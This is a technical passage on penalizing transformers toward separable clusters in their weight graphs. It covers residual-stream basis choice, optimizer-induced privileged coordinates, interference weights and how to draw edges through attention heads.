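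### A penalty with one ordering for the whole stream

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, trained a small transformer with a penalty that treats the stream this way. Their method, Brain-Inspired Modular Training (BIMT), has no clusters. It places the neurons of each layer along a line and charges each weight according to the distance it spans:

loss = prediction error + λ Σ d |w|.

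Here, d is a constant A times the distance along the line between the two neurons, plus a fixed distance between layers. Setting A to 0 leaves an ordinary penalty on the size of all weights. A penalty on cross-cluster weights has the same form, with d = 0 inside a cluster and d = 1 between clusters.

Gradient descent can leave a neuron far from the neurons it connects to. BIMT therefore swaps two neurons in the same layer if this shortens the connections, checking at regular intervals (every 200 steps in the transformer experiment). It tries this only for neurons with a high degree in the weight graph, where degree is the sum of the absolute values of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights.

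In a plain MLP, swapping two neurons leaves the output unchanged as long as each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights move with it. In the residual stream, each block adds its outputs f₁ and f₂ to the existing values x₁ and x₂, giving x₁ + f₁ and x₂ + f₂. Swapping only the block's outputs would give x₁ + f₂ and x₂ + f₁, which is a different function. The swap therefore has to apply to the embeddings and to every matrix that reads from or writes to the stream, so all layers share one permutation. Lim and colleagues draw residual edges for the same reason. The edges have no parameters, but they restrict which reorderings preserve the function. In GPT-2 small, swapping two residual coordinates would move about 324,000 weights, compared with 3,072 for two MLP neurons.

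Because attention heads work independently, BIMT also restricts swaps in attention layers to channels within the same head or whole heads within the same layer.

The penalty covers the embedding and unembedding, the query, key and value matrices, the attention output and both MLP matrices. It doesn't apply to the softmax or the product of queries and keys, since they have no parameters. Liu and colleagues removed LayerNorm, which they think works against sparsity, and left a principled treatment of it to future work.

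They tested the method on a transformer with two layers, one attention head and a residual stream of 32 coordinates. The model saw one example, x₁ and y₁ = wx₁, and then had to compute wx for a new x. The penalty raised the error from 0.000072 to 0.00018, which is 2.5 times as high but still small. The trained network was sparse enough for the active neurons to stand out in a drawing. Several coordinates in the last block correlated with w, and certain pairs fully encoded it, though no single coordinate did.

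This shows that a penalty on the whole stream can work in a very small model. It doesn't test language or normalization, and the model had only one head, so it doesn't test the rule for swapping heads either. Liu and colleagues name language models as future work.

One of their MLP experiments also shows why visible modules may not match capabilities that can be removed separately. A network trained to add numbers modulo 59 developed three clearly separate modules. Deleting any one cut accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%, because all three contributed to the same answer.

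### Unequal degrees

A shared node has edges from the entire model. The table shows how many there are for one residual coordinate in GPT-2 small, which uses a single matrix for both embedding and unembedding. The third column gives each matrix type's share of the graph's total edge weight if all weights have the same size. The last column gives the share after dividing each matrix by its own total, so that all 74 matrices count equally.

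| Matrix type | Edges per coordinate | Share, raw weights | Share, each matrix equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token embedding | 50,257 | 31.0% | 1.4% |
| Position embedding | 1,024 | 0.6% | 1.4% |
| Query, key and value | 27,648 | 17.1% | 48.6% |
| Attention output | 9,216 | 5.7% | 16.2% |
| MLP input | 36,864 | 22.8% | 16.2% |
| MLP output | 36,864 | 22.8% | 16.2% |
| Total | 161,873 | 100% | 100% |

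An MLP neuron has 1,536 edges, 768 incoming and 768 outgoing. A residual coordinate has about 105 times as many.

Every weight matrix either reads from the residual stream or writes to it, so every edge has exactly one end at a residual coordinate. The 768 residual coordinates therefore hold exactly half of the graph's volume however the matrices are rescaled, even though they make up less than 1% of its nodes.

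A cluster without any residual coordinates has no internal edges, so it adds the maximum of 1 to the n-cut. The coordinates' labels also largely determine the rest of the partition. Once they are fixed, the best label for a neuron is usually that of the coordinates it connects to most strongly. Moving a neuron to another cluster hardly changes the cluster volumes, while moving a coordinate changes them about 105 times as much. The quality of the whole partition therefore depends on whether individual coordinates mean anything, which the next section discusses.

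*Clusterability in Neural Networks* warns that a low n-cut indicates good separation only if the clusters have roughly equal volumes. Some of its MLPs had n-cuts near zero because tiny groups of neurons had almost disconnected from the rest, and those networks were retrained. In a transformer, giving every cluster the same number of residual coordinates prevents most such cases.

Rescaling determines which matrices the penalty affects most, though it can't remove the imbalance between nodes. Compared with using raw weights, counting each matrix equally lowers the MLPs' share of the total from 46% to 32% and raises attention's from 23% to 65%.

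The equal-matrix result also depends more than it should on how the software stores the model. If it stores each layer's queries, keys and values in one matrix, attention and the MLPs each get 48%. If it stores every head separately, attention gets 96% and the MLPs get 4%.

A more robust approach is to pool all the matrices of one type, compute C for each pool, and give each type a coefficient. Choosing the coefficients still takes judgement, but the choice is explicit. One drawback is that a layer with large weights can dominate its pool.

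Kofinas and colleagues normalize each layer's weights by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. A clusterability penalty should use only the division, because subtracting the mean would turn a weight of zero into a nonzero edge, and the penalty would then treat two unconnected units as connected.

### Token embeddings

In GPT-2 small, the vocabulary adds 50,257 nodes, about 43% of the graph's nodes, and its edges hold 31% of the model's parameters. If a model has separate embedding and unembedding matrices, each token has an input node and an output node, and the two can be assigned to different clusters.

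Tied embeddings, as in GPT-2, rule this out because the same 768 numbers represent each token when the model reads it and when the model predicts it. If the penalty confines a token's numbers to one of four clusters, the token enters the stream through 192 coordinates and the model can predict it only from the same 192.

Assigning a token to one cluster might work for a rare chemical name, but not for "the", a comma or a line break. The model has to read and predict these tokens for every capability that involves writing English. If they belong to one cluster, the other clusters depend on it for ordinary text, and removing it would damage everything the model writes.

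Leaving the embeddings dense makes an n-cut of zero impossible. Suppose the layers of GPT-2 small are divided into four clusters, and training sets every weight between clusters to zero and leaves all other weights at equal size. The token and position embeddings still connect evenly to all four clusters, so the n-cut of the whole graph is 1.95, compared with 3 for a graph with no cluster structure.

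There are three ways to handle this:

- **Omitting the embeddings** reduces the n-cut in this example to 0, so the score measures only the layers. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* does something similar for CNNs, leaving out the input layer and the final fully connected layers. The drawback is that the graph no longer shows which tokens a cluster serves.
- **Down-weighting them** multiplies their edges by a factor α. The n-cut in the example is 0.47 at α = 0.1 and 0.05 at α = 0.01. The penalty then sorts tokens into clusters only weakly, but it probably sorts rare tokens first, because the prediction loss does less to hold their weights in place. The resulting groups may reflect how often a token occurs more than what it means.
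- **Including them at full weight** makes sense if the vocabulary itself divides by task. Liu and colleagues penalized the embeddings in their toy problems, and the arithmetic transformer from the previous section also had a penalty on every component. Neither model had to write ordinary language.

For a language model, omitting the embeddings is the best default. If researchers want to link particular tokens to a cluster, they can penalize those tokens' embeddings and exempt those of common tokens. That requires a list of tokens or their frequencies, so the penalty would no longer depend on the weights alone.

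### Several narrower transformers side by side

Suppose the penalty succeeds completely. Every residual coordinate, neuron and attention head then has one of k labels, each label has an equal share of them, and every cross-cluster weight in the layers is zero. All the channels of a head must have the same label, because otherwise the head could combine queries from two clusters into one attention pattern.

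The stream vector then splits into k parts, x = (x¹, …, xᵏ). In an MLP block, the neurons of cluster c read only xᶜ and write only to xᶜ, so the block computes

xᶜ + g(xᶜ W_inᶜ) W_outᶜ

for each part separately. Likewise, a head in cluster c takes its queries, keys and values from xᶜ and adds its output to xᶜ. If the parts are independent before a block, they are therefore still independent after it. By induction over the blocks, the model consists of k separate transformers, apart from normalization, whose shared scale still links them.

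The table shows what this means for GPT-2 small with four clusters.

| | Original model | One cluster | All four clusters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stream width | 768 | 192 | 768 |
| Heads per layer | 12 | 3 | 12 |
| MLP neurons per layer | 3,072 | 768 | 3,072 |
| Weights in the layers | 84.9 million | 5.3 million | 21.2 million |
| Weights in the token embedding | 38.6 million | 9.6 million | 38.6 million |

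Each cluster has a quarter of the width but only a sixteenth of the weights in the layers, because both dimensions of every matrix shrink by a factor of four. The four clusters together keep a quarter of the layers' weights. To keep all 84.9 million, a model would have to double its stream to 1,536 coordinates, with twice the heads and neurons, so that each cluster has a width of 384. Its token embedding would also double, to 77 million weights. A penalty that leaves the model's size unchanged therefore reduces its capability unless the original had more weights than it needed.

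The clusters still read the same tokens and contribute to the same prediction. With a dense unembedding, each cluster produces its own score for every token, and the model adds these scores before the softmax:

p(token) ∝ exp(s¹ + … + sᵏ) = exp(s¹) × … × exp(sᵏ).

Removing a cluster removes one factor from this product. Suppose cluster 1 gives two tokens the scores 2 and 0, and cluster 2 gives them 0 and 3. Together, they give the first token a probability of 27%. Without cluster 2, the probability is 88%. The model's prediction reverses even though cluster 1 computes the same scores in both cases. So even if the weights are perfectly separated, the remaining clusters perform well alone only if they have also learned to make good predictions without the missing scores.

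A network can also start close to this limit. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* describes an initialization that gives each hidden neuron one of ten random tags, multiplies the weights between different tags by 0.6, and multiplies those within a tag by 4.6. On average, this gives a matrix between two hidden layers a C of about 0.87 before training. After ordinary training on MNIST, the n-cut was 8.72, compared with 10.02 for a standard initialization, and test accuracy was nearly the same. The effect was much weaker in small CNNs. A transformer version would tag residual coordinates, heads and neurons, and would add no computation during training. The image results don't show whether the structure would persist in a transformer.

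Removing a cluster doesn't require full separation. Cluster 2 can be removed without disturbing the layers of cluster 1 as long as cluster 1 reads nothing from cluster 2, even if cluster 2 reads from cluster 1. We can tell the direction of a connection from the weights, since some matrices read from the residual stream and others write to it, but the n-cut and C penalize both directions equally.

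A penalty could instead count only the weights that lead from cluster 2 to cluster 1. If those weights all reached zero, cluster 1 would be a self-contained, narrower transformer that handles common words and grammar, and cluster 2 would be an add-on that uses its results. This would reduce the need for every cluster to relearn the basics of language within its own 192 coordinates.

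## Choosing the coordinates of the residual stream

The residual coordinates that serve as nodes in a shared-node graph are not necessarily meaningful units. A model can do the same computation in any rotated coordinates, and each rotation gives a different weight graph.

### Same function, different graph

Consider a reading matrix with two residual coordinates and two neurons. If it is the identity matrix, coordinate 1 feeds neuron 1, coordinate 2 feeds neuron 2, and C is 1 with matching labels. Now rotate the residual stream by 45 degrees and rotate the matrix to match. The neurons receive exactly the same inputs as before, but the matrix becomes

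[0.707 0.707; −0.707 0.707].

Every squared entry is 0.5, so C falls to 0.5, the score expected by chance, and the n-cut rises from 0 to 1. For a rotation by θ, C is cos²θ, which is 0.97 at 10 degrees, 0.88 at 20 and 0.75 at 30.

Random rotations have a similar effect in a wide model. If a GPT-2 matrix had four perfectly separated clusters, a random rotation would spread each neuron's weights over all 768 coordinates and lower C from 1 to about 0.25. Conversely, a matrix that scores no better than chance may separate perfectly after the right rotation. A low score in the stored coordinates is therefore weak evidence that the model's computations are entangled.

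Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues (2024), in *SliceGPT*, state the exact form of this function-preserving rewrite. Let Q be an orthogonal matrix, meaning a rotation or reflection, whose inverse is its transpose. The output stays the same under these replacements:

W_E → W_E Q, W_read → Qᵀ W_read, W_write → W_write Q, b_write → b_write Q, W_U → Qᵀ W_U.

Here, b_write is the bias that a block adds to the stream. All other biases stay as they are. The rewrite is exact under three conditions:

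- **Q preserves lengths.** Normalization divides the stream vector by a measure of its length. The vector (3, 4) has length 5 however we rotate it, but doubling its first coordinate gives (6, 4), with length 7.2, and changes the scale of both coordinates. This is why *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) replaces general invertible matrices with orthogonal ones as soon as a model has normalization layers.
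- **Normalization treats all coordinates alike.** RMSNorm does so without its learned gains. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which singles out the direction (1, 1, …, 1), as *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) points out. Ashkboos and colleagues first fold the gains and the mean subtraction into neighbouring matrices, a step that a later section covers.
- **All matrices that touch the stream share one Q.** *ARO* (2026) spells out that this includes the embeddings, every layer and the unembedding.

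A 768 × 768 orthogonal matrix has 768 × 767/2 = 294,528 free angles, so many models have the same outputs as GPT-2 small but different graphs. Rotating the 192 coordinates of one cluster among themselves leaves C unchanged, because it preserves the sum of each neuron's squared weights within the block. These within-cluster rotations account for 73,344 of the angles. C therefore measures how the stream is divided into four subspaces, and the individual coordinates inside a subspace need not mean anything. An n-cut based on absolute values does change under within-cluster rotations.

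### Coordinates that training favours

A few residual coordinates stand out in most trained language models, although none should, given this symmetry. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) examined a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 residual coordinates. In a typical layer, 20 to 60 coordinates reached absolute values above 6, a threshold that only extreme values exceed. Researchers call a basis privileged if its coordinates differ in this way from random directions.

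Their general test uses kurtosis, the average fourth power of the coordinates' deviations from their mean, divided by the squared variance. In an arbitrary basis, each coordinate mixes many features, so the values should follow a normal distribution, which has a kurtosis of 3. (Some papers subtract 3 and report excess kurtosis.) A single large coordinate can raise the kurtosis greatly. For example, if 767 coordinates are each 1 or −1 and one is 20, it is about 91. The kurtosis of the model's activations was far above 3, but after a random rotation it was almost exactly 3.

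To find the cause of the outliers, Elhage and colleagues replaced LayerNorm with a version that treats all coordinates alike, but the outliers remained. They then rotated the weights of that trained model, and its loss hardly changed from about 3.02 nats (the unit of cross-entropy with natural logarithms), so rounding errors in the stored basis were an unlikely cause. They also trained models with fixed random rotations between the stream and the layers. These models performed as well as the original, so a transformer doesn't need a privileged basis. When all layers used the same rotation, the outliers vanished from the stream and appeared in the basis where the layers computed. When every read and write had its own rotation, the outliers almost disappeared.

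The remaining possible cause was Adam, the standard optimizer for language models. Adam divides each weight's update by a running estimate of the size of that weight's gradient, so its updates, unlike those of plain gradient descent, depend on the coordinates used to store the weights.

Later experiments support that explanation. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent (SGD). Excess kurtosis exceeded 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD, which needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss. Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, measured a kurtosis of 140 with Adam, 70 with the related optimizer RMSProp and about 3 with SGD. They also ran Adam in a randomly rotated basis, which removed the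 outliers without making the model worse.

Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, isolates the mechanism inside attention heads, where rotating the queries and keys together also leaves the model's function unchanged. Singh trained copies of a transformer that initially differed only by such rotations. The copies remained equivalent under gradient descent, but under Adam they diverged at the first step, and their query–key products ended up 56% apart. Adam treats two copies identically only if they differ by reordering coordinates or flipping signs, which are also the changes that leave a weight graph the same except for how its nodes are numbered.

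The optimizer is therefore part of the experimental design for a clusterability penalty. Muon, a newer optimizer that makes each update matrix approximately orthogonal, does not itself favour any coordinates. *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) combined Muon with a single-gain normalization layer and extra matrices next to the embeddings. After 100 billion training tokens, excess kurtosis was 0.04, compared with 1,819 for a standard model trained with Adam. Switching to Muon alone did not prevent outliers. The full method added 2% to training time, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters remained free of outliers over a trillion tokens.

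A privileged coordinate may not be meaningful. Kaul and colleagues found outliers in the same coordinates whatever the input, and suspect that the outliers are by-products of the optimizer with no corresponding feature in the text. They also found that the largest weights in their models act on these coordinates, which makes the coordinates hubs in a weight graph. With squared weights, a coordinate whose weights are five times the usual size counts as much as 25 ordinary coordinates, so its label can have a much larger effect on the score.

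Adam may make the stored coordinates a better starting point for clusters by making activations sparser. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (2026) reports that models trained with AdamW, a common variant of Adam, have much sparser activations than models trained with Muon, but the study didn't test clustering.

### Four choices of basis

Researchers can keep the stored coordinates or replace them in three ways.

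| Nodes on the stream | What researchers compute | Extra cost | What a cluster is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored coordinates | Nothing beyond the weights | None | A set of coordinates |
| Coordinates after a learned rotation | One orthogonal matrix for the whole model | One more multiplication per weight matrix at each evaluation | A subspace shared by all layers |
| Directions computed from activations and gradients | A new basis for each layer | Repeated passes over data | A subspace that can differ between layers |
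| Learned features | A large set of directions and the weights between them | Training the features, and many more edges | A set of directions that may span the whole stream |

### Keeping the stored coordinates

The simplest choice is to assign coordinates to clusters arbitrarily and let the clusters acquire meaning during training. The model can then improve C by rotating its weights, which seems to violate the requirement that function-preserving rewrites leave the score unchanged. But rotation preserves lengths, so it can't hide connections the way rescaling can. If C reaches 1 in every layer with matched labels, the subspaces are therefore separate, apart from normalization and any components outside the penalty. A model that reaches this point by rotation alone was already separable, and the rotation aligns its subspaces with the cluster labels.

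Neither the task loss nor weight decay penalizes such a rotation. A model can move from one orientation to another through a continuous series of rotations that all give the same output. The sum of squared weights also stays constant, because a rotation leaves a matrix's Frobenius norm (the square root of that sum) unchanged, as *ProcrustesGPT* (2025) notes. However, C could have local maxima along the way, and a good rotation of a pretrained model may require coordinated changes to all its weights. Published work on clusterability penalties doesn't show how much of the rise in C comes from rotation and how much from changes to the function the model computes.

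Gao and colleagues' weight-sparse transformers are the best evidence that training can make stored coordinates meaningful. The number of nonzero weights depends strongly on the basis. For example, rotating the two-neuron identity matrix by 45 degrees increases the number from two to four. A limit on nonzero weights therefore favours coordinates in which each component needs to read only a few of them.

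Across their test tasks, circuits in the sparse models were roughly 16 times smaller than in dense models with comparable loss. Deleting the few nodes in a circuit severely damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient. Residual stream activations also became sparser as the weights became sparser. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the result to single weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights passed its checks for being individually explainable, a much larger fraction than in dense models, where the same weight can play different roles in many circuits.

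*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026), an Anthropic study discussed below, describes the sparse models as trading capability for interpretability, with larger models achieving a better balance. Larger sparse models can require much more computation, however. If a square matrix keeps one weight in a thousand, it must be about 32 times as wide and as tall to hold as many nonzero weights as a dense one. Hardware that processes the full matrix then does a thousand times as many multiplications. Turner and colleagues also cite a replication by Drori, who found that the small circuits can misrepresent how the model computes its answers.

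The result carries over only partly to a clusterability penalty. A limit on nonzero weights acts on each coordinate separately, whereas rotations within a cluster don't change C. Training on C could therefore produce four meaningful subspaces whose 192 coordinates are as hard to interpret as before. That may be enough to remove a capability, since removal acts on the whole subspace. Researchers who also want to interpret individual coordinates could add a penalty on the absolute size of all weights. A neuron that reads only one coordinate, with weight 1, has a total absolute weight of 1. After a 45-degree rotation it reads two coordinates with weight 0.707 each, for a total of 1.41, so this penalty favours the unrotated arrangement.

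### Learning a rotation together with the clusters

Training can include the rotation as an explicit parameter Q, instead of relying on changes to the weights to produce it. The penalty is then computed on QᵀW for each reading matrix and WQ for each writing matrix, and gradient descent updates Q along with the other parameters. Q has to remain orthogonal throughout training, or the penalty would no longer be computed on the weights of an equivalent model.

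In GPT-2 small, rotating all 84.9 million layer weights takes about 65 billion multiplications, because each weight is used in 768 of them. Running the layers on 768 tokens takes about the same number, and a typical training batch has far more tokens than that.

Compression methods already learn rotations of large models. *ProcrustesGPT* searches for rotations that bring a model's weights close to a chosen structured form that takes less space to store. *SpinQuant* (2024) learns rotations that make a model easier to store at low precision, and according to *KurTail* (2025), it trains some of these rotations on the ordinary prediction loss. A clusterability penalty would need the same methods with a different objective.

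If the model's weights are also being trained, a separate Q adds no new solutions, because the weights can absorb it, though it may still speed up the search. Q is most clearly useful on a frozen model, where it can show, before any fine-tuning, whether separate subspaces already exist.

Such a search needs a baseline, because rotations are flexible enough to produce some apparent structure even from noise. For a random MLP input matrix from a model of GPT-2's shape, with the neurons split into two fixed clusters, C is 0.5 by chance. Random-matrix theory predicts that the best rotation for this one matrix raises C to about 0.7, although the weights contain no clusters. If all 24 MLP matrices have to share the rotation, the best achievable average is only about 0.54, so sharing one rotation across the model strongly protects against false clusters. Running the same search on shuffled copies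 of a real model's weights would give the baseline for that model.

A separate rotation for each block would fit each block better but could add many edges to the graph. The skip connection would have to convert between bases, through the matrix Q₁ᵀQ₂ for blocks with rotations Q₁ and Q₂. In GPT-2 small, this replaces 768 identity edges per block with up to 589,824 edges, many of which could cross between clusters. Ashkboos and colleagues originally planned to use one rotation, but gave each block its own after finding that the signals in different blocks were not aligned. This misalignment could be a problem for a shared rotation, because the best subspaces for one layer may be poor ones for another. But Ashkboos and colleagues chose their rotations to capture as much variance as possible, and the directions with the most variance need not be the ones that separate clusters.

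### Computing a basis from activations and gradients

Weights don't show which directions a model actually uses. A matrix may have large weights on a direction in which the stream never varies, or write to one that no later component uses. Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024), in *The Local Interaction Basis*, remove both kinds of direction by running the model on data. The method starts at the last layer and works backwards, transforming each layer's activations in two steps:

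1. Principal component analysis finds the directions in which the activations vary. The method drops those with almost no variance and rescales the rest to equal variance.
2. The method computes the Jacobian, a matrix of gradients that describes how each direction in this layer affects each feature in the next. It combines the Jacobians from all data points and takes their singular vectors as the new basis, dropping directions with almost no effect and scaling the others by how much they matter.

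The second step should also make the connections between layers sparser, though Bushnaq and colleagues haven't proved that their basis gives the sparsest connections possible. Each edge in the resulting graph measures how much one feature contributes to another, as a quadratic mean over the data. To find modules, they take the logarithm of each edge's size relative to the smallest edge that still matters. An edge 1,000 times that size gets a weight of 6.9 and one 10 times that size gets 2.3, so a hundredfold difference becomes a threefold one. C instead widens the difference by squaring.

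The method worked on small problems. In a transformer trained on modular addition and an MLP trained on CIFAR-10, it isolated features that mattered to the computation, and the CIFAR-10 features interacted more sparsely than principal components. In two language models, GPT-2 small and the much smaller TinyStories-1M, the interactions were still relatively dense and the features were no easier to interpret than principal components. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the method in its current form is not applicable to large language models.

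The computation required is another obstacle to using this basis in a penalty. In a transformer, the Jacobian has an entry for every pair of features and every pair of token positions, so the team had to approximate it by random sampling. Because the basis depends on the weights, a penalty would need to recompute it regularly during training, and the score could then change because the basis changed. The result is no longer a weight graph, since its nodes and edges both depend on a dataset. Rotating each layer separately also brings back the problem of dense skip connections.

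A more basic reason for the poor results on language models may be the method's assumption that a layer has no more features than dimensions. Bushnaq and colleagues discuss the alternative, superposition, in which a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. If language models do this, no rotation of the stream can give every feature its own coordinate.

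### Learned features and unwanted edges

The fourth choice is to use the features themselves as nodes, even if they outnumber the stream's dimensions. Researchers usually find features by training a wide auxiliary network in which only a few units are active at once. The edge between two features is the virtual weight between the direction the first writes to the stream and the direction the second reads from it. Like other virtual weights, it doesn't depend on the stored coordinates.

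Superposition, though, can add connections to the graph that the model's computation doesn't require. For example, three features in two dimensions can point at most 120 degrees away from each other. At that angle, each overlaps with the other two by −0.5, so the graph connects them.

The problem grows with the number of features. Turner and colleagues studied a model with 4,096 features and a 256-dimensional residual stream. Suppose each feature reads and writes along its own unit-length direction, and the only intended connection is from each feature to itself. However we arrange the directions, the squared virtual weights sum to at least 4,096²/256 = 65,536. The intended connections contribute only 4,096 of this, or one sixteenth. If we divide the features into four equal clusters and the overlaps spread evenly, C is about 0.30, barely above the 0.25 expected by chance, even though no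 intended connection crosses a cluster boundary.

A clusterability penalty could in principle move the unwanted edges inside the clusters. If each cluster keeps its 1,024 features in its own 64 dimensions, C is 1 and the squared virtual weights still total 65,536. But the typical overlap between two features in the same cluster doubles, from 0.06 to 0.12. That could hurt the model if clusters correspond to capabilities, because features that serve the same capability are more likely to be active together, and overlaps are most harmful when both features are active. The prediction loss and the penalty may therefore conflict in a model with many features, and no published experiment shows which would have the stronger effect.

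Turner and colleagues show that unwanted connections of this kind exist in a trained one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters and no normalization. They call a virtual weight an interference weight if it is irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. They replaced the model's MLP with a transcoder, a network that reproduces the MLP's output using 4,096 features, and then wrote out every connection between tokens, positions, features and output tokens. This gave 331 million virtual weights, more than 100 times the number of parameters.

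For example, in the word ACETYLCHOLINE, the model should predict "E" after the token "IN", and it gives "E" a fairly high score. But the largest virtual weight from "IN" to an output token points to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so any effect this weight has makes the prediction worse. The weight persists because other paths through the model usually outweigh it.

To find such weights systematically, the team measured two properties. A weight's effectiveness is an estimate of how much removing it would change the model's output probabilities. Its helpfulness is how much removing it would raise the loss, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size, which is a problem for any graph that treats a large virtual weight as an important connection. Size is sometimes a good guide, as with a feature for Chinese text whose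 largest weights all pointed to plausible characters. Effectiveness was more reliable, and the most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful.

Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by only about 0.01 nats. Removing 85% raised it by about 0.07 and still left about 50 million edges. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, almost half had positive helpfulness. The team estimates that keeping 90% of the total helpfulness would take 2.4% of the weights, or about 8 million, which is nearly three times the original model's parameter count. They suspect that a better measure of importance would not make the graph much sparser and that progress depends on finding a better basis.

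These measurements take too much compute for a penalty that training evaluates at every step. Estimating effectiveness took about 537 million tokens, and measuring helpfulness took so much compute that the team did it only for samples of the weights. The transcoder needed about 1.6 billion activation vectors for one layer, and it would become outdated as the penalty changed the model. Putting the pressure on the features instead of the model would take less compute. Turner and colleagues mention transcoders whose training masks most of the virtual weights, so that each feature depends on only a few earlier ones. This makes the description of the model sparser but leaves the model's own weights unchanged.

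Feature clusters are also harder to remove cleanly. A cluster of 1,024 features can span all 256 dimensions of the stream, so deleting every direction it uses could delete the whole stream. Researchers would have to switch off the features one by one inside the auxiliary network, which would add that network's errors to the edited model.

### Decomposing the parameters instead

Parameter decomposition avoids choosing a node basis by dividing up the weights themselves. Turner and colleagues summarize the main methods. Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition writes all of a network's parameters as a sum of components, each of which can span several matrices. Training favours simple components that add up to the original parameters, with only a few needed for any given input. Stochastic Parameter Decomposition uses smaller pieces, each the product of one column vector and one row vector, and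 estimates their importance by switching them off at random. Later work applies it to small transformers, including GPT-2. If we rotate the residual stream, every component rotates with it and the sum still gives an equivalent model, so the stored coordinates need no special meaning. A cluster then becomes a group of components that researchers can subtract from the weights. But the decomposition requires data and its own training run, so it suits analysing a finished model better than supplying a penalty at every training step. It also doesn't remove interference. Turner and colleagues expect similar unwanted connections when one component writes to the residual stream and another reads from it.

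## Drawing edges through attention heads and gated MLPs

One objection to weight graphs for transformers is that attention has no natural graph. An MLP has a fixed number of units, but the number of signals in an attention layer grows with the length of the text. With 1,000 tokens, every residual coordinate takes 1,000 values and each head compares about half a million pairs of tokens, so it isn't clear how large the graph should be. Reducing the text to one token doesn't help, because each head then gives that token all its attention whatever the score, and the queries and keys have no effect.

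### One graph for any number of tokens

The objection applies to a graph of signals, but a weight graph represents parameters, and a transformer uses the same parameters at every position. Elhage and colleagues write a head's computation as two operations, with the attention pattern mixing positions and the OV matrix acting on each token's vector by itself. In GPT-2 small, the QK and OV matrices are both 768 × 768 whether the text has five tokens or a thousand.

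Drawing a copy of the graph for each position would not change the score. If each coordinate has the same label in all n copies, the total weight inside clusters and the total weight between them both grow n-fold, so C and the n-cut stay the same. The only new edges join a head's value channel at one position to the same channel at another, and these never cross a cluster boundary. Including them would inflate the volumes, as the identity edges of the residual stream did.

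Convolutional networks set a precedent for sharing nodes across token positions. They apply the same kernel all over an image, and Hod and colleagues' graph has one node per channel regardless of the number of pixels. Studies of transformer circuits also share nodes across positions. When Gao and colleagues prune a node, they remove it at every token position. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) draws a model with two attention blocks as a graph of 15 edges, or 23 when queries and keys have their own nodes, and doesn't explicitly count edges between positions. The convolutional precedent is not entirely encouraging, because *Clusterability in Neural Networks* reports that neither regularization nor initialization made CNNs clusterable.

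A graph without positions doesn't show whether a head attends to the previous token or to one 500 tokens back. Two capabilities that use the same coordinates at different positions share all their nodes, even if their signals never interact. A head with large OV weights can also move very little information if it usually attends to a token that has almost nothing for it to copy. Measuring any of this requires running the model on text, and the result would no longer be a weight graph.

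### Matrix entries or blocks

There are two ways to draw edges inside a head. The first uses the entries of the query, key, value and output matrices as edges. The nodes are the residual coordinates and the head's channels. Each query channel is multiplied only by the key channel with the same index, so the two can share a node. A head in GPT-2 small then has 64 query–key nodes and 64 value nodes. Gao and colleagues define their nodes similarly, and some channels in their sparse models have a clear role. The circuit for closing quotation marks uses one query–key channel to find the opening mark and one value channel to copy its type.

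The second definition first multiplies the head's matrices together to form the QK and OV matrices. Edges then run directly between residual coordinates, and the head's channels drop out of the graph. The edge weight between clusters a and b is the Frobenius norm of the block of the QK or OV matrix with rows in a and columns in b. An OV block measures how strongly the head copies from cluster a at one position to cluster b at another. A QK block measures how strongly the query token's coordinates in a combine with the key token's coordinates in b to change the attention score.

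The entry-based definition depends on an arbitrary choice of channels. Suppose a head has two channels, and its query and key matrices are both the identity, so C is 1 for each. Now change the basis with

M = [1 1; 0 1],

multiplying the query matrix by M and the key matrix by the inverse transpose of M:

W_Q = [1 1; 0 1], W_K = [1 0; −1 1].

Each matrix now has three nonzero entries of size 1, one of which crosses between clusters, so C falls to 2/3 in both. The attention scores don't change, because the QK matrix W_Q W_Kᵀ = M M⁻¹ is still the identity. Replacing the cross-cluster 1 in M with 10 lowers C to 0.02, again without changing the scores.

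A basis change can also hide a real connection. Suppose W_Q is [1 1; 0 1] and W_K is the identity. The QK matrix is then [1 1; 0 1], so a third of its squared weight crosses between clusters. Multiplying the first query channel by 10 and dividing the first key channel by 10 gives

W_Q = [10 1; 0 1], W_K = [0.1 0; 0 1].

C rises from 0.67 to 0.99 for the queries and stays at 1 for the keys, while the QK matrix and its cross-cluster weight are unchanged. Weight decay would resist this change because the sum of squared weights grows from 5 to 103, but a strong clusterability penalty could outweigh it. A score of 0.99 proves very little about the QK matrix's cross-cluster weight, although a perfect score on both matrices proves that the QK matrix has no cross-cluster blocks, provided that each query–key channel has one label.

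Apart from reordering the heads, these basis changes are the only ways to rewrite the weights of an ordinary attention layer without changing its function. Tran, Bui and colleagues (2026) state this as a theorem in *Functional Equivalence in Attention*. If two attention layers compute the same function for every input, we can turn one into the other by reordering the heads and applying one invertible matrix to each head's queries and keys and another to its values and outputs. The theorem excludes only special cases, such as heads with identical QK matrices. The swaps within a head that Brain-Inspired Modular Training allows are a small subset of these changes.

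Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, counts the redundant degrees of freedom this leaves in the attention weights, meaning those that training can change without changing the model. A head with D channels has D² of them in its queries and keys and another D² in its values and outputs. With H heads of the usual size, they make up 1/(2H) of the attention weights. For GPT-2 small, that is 1/24, or about 1.2 million.

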